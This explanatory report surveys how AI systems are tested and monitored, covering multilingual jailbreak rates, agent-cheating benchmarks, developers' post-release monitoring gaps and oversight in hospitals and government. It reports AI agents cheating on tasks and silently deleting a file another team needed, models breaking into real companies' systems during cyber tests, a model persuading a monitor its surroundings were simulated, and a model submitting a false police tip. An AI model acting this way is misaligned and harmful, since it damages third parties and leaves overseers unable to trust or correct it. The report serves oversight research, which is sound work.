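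This neglect has had severe effects. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4's safeguards failed on fewer than 1% of harmful requests in English but on 79% in low-resource languages, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts. More recent tests of large companies' models have found much lower failure rates.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,235 harmful tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive information. The researchers wrote 496 of the tasks and took the other 739 from an earlier dataset, and native speakers translated the tasks into Korean. Models generally helped less with the tasks in Korean than in English, although the researchers had expected Korean settings to weaken the models' safeguards. For some models, this difference was smaller when the scenario was set in Korea rather than the United States.

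Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, put 315 harmful prompts to GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models in ten languages, ten times each. They tested 61 configurations, some of which were the same model at different settings. Failure rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 configurations, including all 16 from Grok, failed most often in English. Grok's failure rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The researchers checked Grok's answers and found that failure to understand the Bengali prompts explained very little of this difference.

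At least one small open model still gives unsafe answers more often in other languages than in English. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024, gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts but 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in five other languages (9.3%). Rates ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. Software translated the prompts and a small AI model judged the answers, but no native speakers checked either. The English result is also uncertain, because zero failures in 75 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 4%.

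*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examines the activity inside models that is associated with refusing a request. For most combinations of a model with Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili, harmful prompts produced less than 10% of the refusal signal they produced in English. A weak signal is a reason to worry, but it doesn't show how often the models gave harmful answers.

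The language gap may now be larger in open models than in closed ones. When Lee and colleagues asked directly for harmful help, without trying to trick the models, closed models were slightly more cautious in Korean than in English, while open models were less cautious. If this pattern holds more widely, the least protected people are those who use a little-known model in a little-studied language. However, the studies used different prompts and judges, so their failure rates are not directly comparable.

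Poor testing can also leave a model too cautious. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages and found that some refused harmless requests in low-resource scripts while others gave unsafe answers. Safety verdicts agreed across languages for only 12.8% of prompts. If this means that all 12 languages had to match, the standard is demanding, because a model that gave the expected verdict 84% of the time in each language, independently of the others, would do so in all 12 for only about 12% of prompts.

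Safety training can carry over to languages not included in it. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports safety training in 43 languages and tests in 16 others. Average failure rates for one small open model, Apertus-8B, fell from between 10% and 14% to 2.3% or less in both the trained and untrained languages. A developer may not need separate training data for every language, but it took tests in the untrained languages to show that the training worked there.

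A long list of supported languages is weak evidence that a screen works well in each of them. One automated screen for harmful content covers 119 languages, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, but such screens rely heavily on data machine-translated from English. *A Translational Note* mentions research in which screens designed mainly for English became much less accurate when researchers fully adapted the prompts to African languages.

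### Flagships and cheaper models

Most public data on AI safety comes from developers' own tests, which makes it hard to compare companies or even two models from the same company. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which launched in December 2026, makes comparison easier by running many models through the same tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

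Among the 20 models in this test, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but its true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences among the models that cheated least could therefore be due to chance, but chance cannot explain the gap between Astra and Flash.

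The tracker shows that models differ, but not that less testing caused the differences. Gray Swan didn't measure how much testing each developer did before release, and the models also differ in size and training. Google may have tested Flash thoroughly, seen the cheating and released the model anyway. The ranking also depends on the benchmark. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the best at resisting one kind of attack on agents. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It has a written policy on this possible conflict of interest.

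Results for models in the same family better show whether tests of a flagship can stand in for tests of the others. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper version of Astra, cheated in 1.1% of runs. Testers got past its safeguards against chemical weapons in 2.3% of attempts, compared with 1.4% for Astra. Testing only Astra would have given a fairly good idea of Sol's behaviour. Assuming that one model's results applied to another would have been badly wrong at Google, where Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

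The public record is also thinner for Sol. Gray Swan lists 16 results for Astra but nine for Sol, although both reports have the same date. Neon and Hydrogen have eight each, so such a gap is not a general rule, and the counts don't cover OpenAI's own tests.

An updated model can behave better or worse than its predecessor. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, while Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%. But in the multilingual tests by Zhang and colleagues, the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers 4.4% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the older Claude 3 Haiku at the same settings. Both rates are low, but evaluators cannot rely on an older model's results to judge its successor.

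### Should the most capable models come first?

Developers have good reasons to focus testing on their most capable models, which are the first to acquire dangerous abilities and can do more damage when they make mistakes. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute warns that the consequences could grow as models improve even if the rate of cheating stays the same, because a more capable model may cheat in ways that are more harmful and harder to detect.

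Testing the strongest model also gives a rough upper limit on what weaker ones can do. If experts try hard and cannot get useful help with a biological weapon from a company's best model, even with its safeguards off, a weaker model with the same training data and tools is unlikely to provide it. The developer can then reasonably test the weaker model less for that danger, unless it has specialist training or better tools.

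The argument is much weaker for safeguards and honesty. A small model that can't design a weapon may still be more likely than the flagship to help with fraud or delete a colleague's file. Small models can also easily cause many everyday harms that require no advanced ability, such as getting a dose wrong or putting a false statement in a social worker's notes.

Cheap models may also handle far more work than flagships. Suppose a flagship does a million tasks a month, fails in 1% of them and causes £200 of harm per failure, while a cheaper model does ten million, fails in 10% and causes £5 per failure. The expected harm is £2 million a month from the flagship and £5 million from the cheaper model. A developer that considered only the worst possible failure would put nearly all its testers on the flagship.

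*Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that between 15% and 50% of successful attacks also work on other models. Every attack that works on the flagship model is therefore worth trying on the other models in its family, but a model that resists them all may still have weaknesses of its own.

Results carry over better between types of harm within one model. Zhang and colleagues found that models that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused others too, although the pattern was less clear on a second set of prompts. Their statistical model could also predict failures in a language it had not seen, scoring 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Local tests are still needed, because some prompts, particularly about theft and weapons, were unexpectedly hard for models to handle safely in certain languages.

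A developer can check whether a flagship model's results apply to a cheaper model by running the same small set of tests on both. Gray Swan needed only 25 scenarios to show that Neon's cheating rate was a poor guide to Hydrogen's.

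## What do AI companies watch after release, and what have they missed?

After releasing a model, a developer can watch what people and AI agents do with it instead of guessing which situations to test, provided it can see the traffic. The best-documented gaps in this monitoring are at Anthropic, which reported in 2026 that it had barely watched several kinds of activity. Some of this activity was by its most capable models, and none of it came from ordinary customers.

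### Software first, then a few investigators

Anthropic's released models come with classifiers that read inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited requests, such as those for malware, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Staff turn written rules about what to allow into training examples, train a classifier on them and check that it still stops harmful requests. After releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic consulted experts and rewrote the biology rules so that the classifier would stop far fewer harmless questions (Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

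Some screening tools detect only material that somebody has already identified. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. About 84% came from hash matching, in which software compares a file with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. A classifier that looks for new images produced 13%. Matching a fingerprint is much easier than judging an unfamiliar picture, so these figures don't show that known images are more common than new ones.

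Anthropic (2026) reports banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or about 7,900 a day. Many bans need little investigation, such as those for using Claude from a country Anthropic doesn't serve. People study far fewer cases in depth. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over the year to March 2026, and about two-thirds had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

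Investigators look at misuse of smaller models as well as the flagship. The case studies in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) involve Haiku, the company's small, cheap line, as well as Sonnet and Opus.

### Traffic that developers can't read

A developer often sells its model through another company's cloud, and the cloud company then decides what to check. Amazon Bedrock, for example, offers businesses models from several developers. AWS's *Abuse detection* says that Amazon may run classifiers on this traffic, but no person reviews users' prompts or the models' answers. Amazon may give the model's developer anonymised figures, but it does not store the text or pass it on. The developer could therefore learn that harmful requests had become more common without being able to read any of them.

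This policy makes sense for a hospital or a law firm, and software can still flag a harmful request as it arrives. But if Amazon discovered in September that a classifier had been faulty since March, it would have no text to re-examine. Only customers that had kept their own records could find out what the classifier had missed. The same problem arises wherever a provider agrees not to retain a customer's data.

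With open-weight models, the developer sees no traffic at all, so its last chance to add a safeguard is before release.

Anthropic also reduces its cyber safeguards for outside evaluators and some early-access partners, because testers can't measure what a model can do if a filter keeps stopping it. These groups are small, and Anthropic could monitor their traffic. They use strong models with weak filters, so the risk per exchange is probably well above average.

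### Anthropic's own staff and agents

AI companies also use their own models heavily. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of how it monitored this use in mid-2026. AI monitors read records after the fact, at rates that depend partly on what an agent could do. For most staff, one monitor reads all of the model's reasoning and output in the most common agent tools. Another reads a quarter of the exchanges in which a coding agent might take an action with real effects. For some other internal traffic, the rate is 0.2% or less. A second automated stage removes most of the false alarms, along with some true ones, and researchers then read about 50 records a week.

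This is triage by risk, with no obvious role for fame, but it had gaps. In one incident, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent could start other agents, which were also unmonitored, and it deleted some unrelated jobs, apparently by accident. Anthropic found out because of the damage. It said its monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of such clusters.

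thezvi objects to leaving any kind of activity entirely unchecked, and suggests giving every output at least a small random chance of review. That would cost little and would give the company some evidence about activity that it currently assumes is safe.

### Eleven months without biology filters

Anthropic uses contractors to talk to its models and rate their answers to help train them. In May 2025 it began releasing models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the human feedback platforms the contractors use. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which describes Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

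This happened because the contractors' traffic carried a flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use, and the flag switched off both blocking and logging. A model could therefore answer a dangerous question without any alert reaching a reviewer, and the only way to find the exchange later was to go back to the raw transcripts. A company may have good reasons to let testers past a filter, but it can still record what the filter would have stopped.

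The people on these platforms were contractors vetted by outside vendors, not trusted employees. Anthropic admitted that many vendors' checks could not have kept out someone who wanted to build such a weapon, and thought that such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate fixed answers.

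After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the 11 months and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but did find a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful purposes.

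Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This is probably right, but the check was thinnest for red-teaming, which Anthropic had itself named as a job that a dangerous person could have taken. Its staff read only 30 of those 378 transcripts. Even if a random 30 include nothing concerning, up to about 35 of the 378 could be concerning. Sonnet 5 may also have missed some transcripts.

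Anthropic wrote that the discovery implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its previous risk report, from February, had not considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. Triage could not have corrected this omission, because it only ranks activities that someone has already listed. In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of what the risk had been in February from "very low" to "low".

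The same platforms had another failure. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had gained access to models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, that access included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, again without the biology filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but by then the access had lasted several weeks.

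### A search that missed a break-in

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In the tests, which an outside partner had built, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the usual cyber safeguards.

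Anthropic began looking for such incidents after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a sealed test environment. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It relied on an AI agent to search them because there were so many and it wanted to publish quickly. US Rep. Casar's office asked in a letter whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

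The agent had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In September, Anthropic reported that they included a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

The incidents did real damage. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. The four incidents spanned seven runs, each with roughly 10 to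 34 hours of active work, so a person alerted early would have had time to step in.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including other evaluations, training environments and the logs of agents that work under other agents. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. At two minutes per transcript, a person would have needed about 51,000 six-hour working days to read them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

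This is fairly reassuring, since the wider search covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as the original one. But Anthropic had only four known cases to check it against, and a search that catches all four could still have a true recall of only about 50%. The search also relied on Claude to judge other Claude models. In a separate test, Anthropic found that its new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

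In the spring, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and had extended the monitoring of its internal agents. "What this work missed was evaluations," it wrote, especially those run by third parties. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it usually ran automated reviews afterwards, on only a sample of transcripts.

The company had largely relied on the test environment being sealed. It now asks outside testers to verify that it is sealed before every evaluation, give the model explicit limits, and run a live monitor that ends the exercise and alerts a person if the model goes outside those limits.

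### A false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The website gave no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

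In an automated exercise, Haiku had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Haiku sent it. The police say the company told them on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic says it told them on 8 October, and it published its report the next day.

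The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They did not explain why it was marked as spam. In a statement, they called the two-month delay in "detecting and reporting the incident to the City" unacceptable and said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

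Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have been producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone, and that the company had informed the department as soon as its technical review was complete. That review can account for only the last nine or ten days of the delay. For most of the delay, nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip, most likely because the company reviewed only a sample of most evaluation transcripts after the fact, a practice it had described in August.

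Anthropic had finished its search of 481 million transcripts by 9 September and reported no further cases "of similar or worse severity" to the break-ins. That report could be accurate even if the search included Haiku's run, because Haiku's false tip was much less serious than breaking into a company. The tip could still have sent detectives after the wrong person, but the police website's spam filter, which was not part of Anthropic's oversight, seems to have prevented that.

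The tip was one of several unintended actions described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In other cases, stronger models ran commands on an outside server or reached data behind a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had notified each agency. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

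### OpenAI sets coverage by capability

OpenAI now bases its monitoring requirements on a model's capability. It monitors every reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026). Probes first check the model's internal activity for warning signs. An AI reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation follow before people respond.

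This coverage is recent. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week outside exercise, which found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began on 21 July.

OpenAI had announced more monitoring in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. One reason was the widely reported incident in which its models got into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a cybersecurity test. The other was early evidence that Astra might reach OpenAI's "critical" level of hacking ability. It would be unfair to say that OpenAI acted only because of bad publicity, since the incident was also new evidence of risk and the evidence about Astra came from measuring what the model could do.

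It is reasonable to choose which models to monitor by capability, as it is for testing before release, and doing so covers models the public has never heard of. But if Anthropic had monitored only models at least as capable as Mythos 5, it would have missed the break-ins by the two Opus models and Haiku's false tip. A rule that also took account of the setting, such as whether a model had internet access or was running without its usual safeguards, would have covered more of these cases.

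### Famous models in neglected settings

These failures fit poorly with a simple version of the claim that attention follows prominence. Mythos was among Anthropic's most capable and most discussed models, yet the company didn't notice what some copies of it were doing for weeks or months. Neglect often depended on where a model was used. Anthropic tuned the biology filter on its public product in fine detail after release, but it had left its biology filters off for 50,000 contractors for almost a year.

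None of these settings had much public visibility, which fits a broader version of the claim. Another possible explanation is that, in each case, Anthropic assumed something else made close monitoring unnecessary. It trusted vendors to vet the contractors, a sealed environment to contain the cyber tests, and written instructions to keep Haiku from misbehaving. Staff who believe a setting is safe have little reason to watch it, whether or not the public knows about it.

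Anthropic could reconstruct these events because it had kept the records. Similar failures on a cloud service that stores no text might never be discovered. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often such failures happen, or to which company has the worst gaps.

They also make Anthropic look worse than companies that have published less. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. In September, OpenAI released six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour under a voluntary scheme (OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). Google's Gemini got into three companies' websites by guessing during a security test in May, and Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to Bot Mutiny.

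The law may not correct this imbalance. The EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that the duty begins only once a company knows about one. A company that searches its records exposes itself to legal duties and bad publicity that it could have avoided by not looking.

Even Anthropic's disclosures are selective. The company asked a Claude model with access to internal documents to review its August risk report. The model objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report anyway.

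Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, welcomed Anthropic's voluntary disclosures in October but said they showed the need for independent verification. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four break-ins for at least eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR can therefore look beyond the records Anthropic chose to search.

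## How much checking do AI systems get in hospitals, public agencies and ordinary firms?

An organisation that uses an AI system often knows things the developer can't. A hospital knows how its own nurses record symptoms and what later happened to each patient, so it can check whether a model that worked elsewhere also works there. Many organisations do some of this checking, but how much they do seems to depend heavily on money, staff and who has to do the paperwork.

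### Which hospitals test their models?

The best national figures come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), by ONC, the US government's health technology office. It used a 2024 survey that about half of the hospitals answered. Of those that answered, 71% had predictive AI in their electronic health records. This AI estimates, for example, how likely a patient is to fall, miss an appointment or develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

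The hospitals with predictive AI reported what share of their models someone had tested on data from their own hospital or health system.

| Type of check | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know | None (by subtraction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% | About 3% |
| Bias between groups of patients | 57% | 17% | 21% | About 5% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% | About 3% |

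Very few hospitals said they tested nothing. Many more didn't know whether they did, even though the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. A department may have checked a model for bias without telling that person, but the hospital is then unlikely to act on the results.

Some reports give lower figures from the same kind of survey. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, reports that 58.1% of hospitals monitored models after launch in 2024. This is almost certainly the share that monitored all or most of their models, since 79% monitored at least some. In an analysis of the previous year's survey, the University of Minnesota similarly reports that 61% of hospitals tested for accuracy and 44% for bias. The lower figures are arguably more useful, because a hospital with ten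 models counts toward the 79% even if it monitors only one.

The share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models for bias rose from 44% in 2023 to 57% in 2024. ONC's breakdown by type of hospital shows that the improvement was uneven, though it appears to count only hospitals that tested all or most of their models.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
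| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |

Between 2023 and 2024, accuracy testing rose by ten percentage points in hospitals that belonged to a chain and fell by three points in independent ones. Some of this gap may come from how the survey counts tests. A chain can test a model once on patients from all its hospitals, and each hospital can then report having tested it. The average result could still hide a failure at the chain's only rural hospital, where patients may be older and staff may order fewer blood tests.

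Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to report testing their predictive AI models locally, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Paige Nong, who led the study it describes, said that better-funded hospitals can design models for their own patients and test them in-house, while hospitals with fewer resources buy products "off the shelf". Bought products may fit local patients less well, so the hospitals that most need local testing often have the fewest resources for it.

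Fierce Healthcare also reports that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them locally than hospitals that used a model from their records vendor. This is a large gap in testing, because 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from their records vendor in 2024. A hospital that can build a model already has the staff and data to test one. It may also trust its own work less than a product that hundreds of other hospitals have bought. The choice of vendor also seems to matter, since 80% of the market leader's customers tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 52% of other vendors' customers.

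The survey can't show whether hospitals test their most dangerous models first. A hospital that tests its sepsis model but not its billing model gives the same answer as one that does the opposite. Use grew fastest in billing, from 36% to 61% of hospitals with predictive AI in a year, and in scheduling, from 51% to 67%. Many of these uses are probably harmless, but if a clinic double-books patients because software wrongly predicts that they won't turn up, sick people could be left waiting.

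### Medical images and written notes

Regulators check some medical AI before hospitals can buy it, but hospitals still have reason to test it themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved 1,357 AI-enabled devices by December 2025. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and medical journals for evidence on these devices. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had studies that measured outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions.

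That standard is too strict for some products, since software that sharpens a scan may not need a trial that measures deaths. Lunde's search could also have missed studies that didn't name the device. Still, a hospital can learn little from clearance alone about whether a device will help its patients.

About a quarter of US hospitals used FDA-cleared imaging AI in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025). By 2025, 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images, according to Richwine, Everson and Nong's *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (2026). The surveys defined imaging AI differently, so they give only a rough measure of the increase.

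Generative AI, which writes text, has spread even faster. Richwine and colleagues report that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025, up from 32% in 2024. In 73% of hospitals it wrote notes from recorded conversations between clinicians and patients, much like the transcription tools that worried British social workers. About a third used it for discharge summaries, and about a third offered patients a chatbot.

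ONC's 2024 testing figures cover only predictive models, so they don't show whether hospitals test these tools. Generated text is also harder to test. A hospital can compare a sepsis score with whether the patient developed sepsis, but someone has to listen to the recording or remember the appointment to find an invented symptom in a note. Richwine and colleagues warn that such rapid adoption probably makes it harder to develop effective governance.

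Average performance can also hide failures in the most important part of a task. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a voice-based system for monitoring patients that completed 94% of its questions about daily activities but fewer than 10% of those about treatments. A hospital that tracked only the overall completion rate might not notice that the system rarely recorded whether patients were taking their medicine.

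### Twelve studies that mention no continuing oversight

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent". He doesn't name the review, so readers can't easily check how the studies were chosen or what counted as a formal mechanism.

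A paper that doesn't mention oversight is weak evidence that a hospital has none. A hospital may have a committee that meets every month to discuss a model's mistakes, but researchers writing about the model's accuracy in its first six weeks have little reason to mention it. They may also submit the paper before the committee first meets.

The less often researchers mention oversight when it exists, the less we can infer from studies that don't mention it. Suppose half of all deployments have formal clinician oversight. If every study of such a deployment mentioned it, the chance that none of 12 studies would mention it is 0.5¹², or about 1 in 4,000. If only one in ten did, each study would have a 95% chance of not mentioning it, and the chance for all 12 would be 0.95¹², or 54%.

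There is some evidence that researchers leave out this kind of detail. Another review, *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that studies reported the involvement of clinical staff inconsistently and often selectively, which frequently hid how extensive it was and whether it continued.

ONC's survey provides more direct evidence because it asked hospitals what they did, and 79% reported some evaluation or monitoring after launch. This is consistent with the review, because a data analyst can monitor a model's accuracy without a clinician's involvement. Hospitals might also describe their own practices too favourably. The 12 studies that don't describe clinician oversight offer little for a hospital to copy if it wants to set up its own.

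### "High-impact" AI in the US government

US federal agencies have to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* reports more than 3,600 uses in 2025, up from about 2,133 in 2024, and attributes the rise to both wider reporting and more use. The health department listed the most active uses, 447, followed by NASA with 425 and the Department of Veterans Affairs with 367 (Government Executive, 2026).

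Agencies labelled 445 of the uses, or about one in eight, "high-impact". A 2025 memo from the White House budget office (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, defines a use as high-impact when the AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. That would normally include software that helps decide who receives a benefit, but not a tool that sorts a department's press cuttings.

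For each high-impact use, an agency has to test the system before launch, assess its likely effects, watch for harm and train the people who operate it. It also has to provide human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. An agency that had not put these practices in place by 3 April 2026 was supposed to stop using the system.

The label is meant to direct attention by risk, regardless of how well known a system is. A little-known model that ranks disability claims should get more checks than a chatbot that has been in the news. But each agency decides which of its own uses get the label, and applying it creates a lot of work.

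FedScoop, a government technology news site, asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline. Some had met the requirements, and others still had work to finish. A few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely, and some had reclassified uses so that the requirements no longer applied. FedScoop also reported that several agencies changed their inventories around that time, sometimes removing the high-impact label.

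An agency may be right to remove a label. It might apply the label cautiously at first, then look more closely and find that a person makes the decision without relying much on the software. But agencies also had an obvious incentive to reach that conclusion just before the deadline. To judge whether a removal was justified, an outsider would need to read the agency's reasons and see how staff use the software.

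Agencies decided that a further 110 uses were not high-impact, even though they fell into categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact. The official count of 445 high-impact uses excludes them, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an unofficial analysis. Agencies therefore excluded roughly one presumed high-impact use for every four they labelled high-impact. These 110 would be a good place for an auditor to start, because each resembles a use that OMB considers dangerous.

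An agency can also keep the label but waive one or more required practices if its chief AI officer decides in writing that they would increase overall risk or interfere with critical work. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report on their waivers, but no government-wide count appears to be public. Without one, outsiders can't tell how many of the 445 uses receive every check.

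Some AI use hardly appears in the inventory. Agencies now report certain widely used commercial tools in consolidated entries instead of writing a separate one for every office that has an AI assistant. One entry can therefore cover thousands of employees who do very different things. If one of them uses the assistant to summarise evidence in an asylum case, the summary could influence the decision even though the inventory lists only an ordinary office product. The memo also doesn't cover national security systems, some of which could do great harm.

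The inventory counts uses rather than decisions, so a system that affects a million veterans counts the same as one that helps a single laboratory. It lists the systems agencies report having but gives little information about how much anyone checks them.

### Uses that nobody has assessed

The Netherlands has had a public register of government algorithms since 2022. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked central government organisations which AI systems they had. The Court reported in *Focus on AI in central government* that 70 organisations were using or testing 433 systems, only about 5% of which were in the register. Registration was not yet legally required, and some of the missing systems were small experiments.

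The auditors also found that organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of their systems. For the 110 American uses, by contrast, an official looked at each one and decided that it was not high-impact. That decision may be wrong, but an auditor or a journalist can dispute it. When nobody has assessed a system, there is no decision to dispute, and the system gets few checks by default.

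Systems that need little review and systems that need more can look the same from outside, since neither gets much. Many of the unassessed Dutch systems may well be harmless. A tool that searches a ministry's own library, for example, doesn't need monthly review by a committee, and an official could establish that in an hour. Until someone does, the organisation can't tell which of its systems are library tools and which influence decisions about people's taxes.

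### Denied in 1.2 seconds

Private firms rarely publish inventories, so the best evidence about them tends to come from leaks and lawsuits. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, a large American health insurer, used software called PxDx. The software checked whether the diagnosis on each claim was one for which Cigna considered the treatment justified. If so, Cigna could pay automatically; otherwise, the claim went to one of Cigna's doctors to reject.

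Internal records showed that the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 10,000 hours if they had spent two minutes on each claim. A former Cigna doctor said that reviewers signed off the rejections in batches of 50, taking about ten seconds per batch, without opening the patients' files.

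Every rejection had a doctor's name on it, so human review formally covered all of them, but nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds. The process gave the doctors no reason to open the file, which is a different problem from reviewers becoming less careful when they are in a hurry, as they often do.

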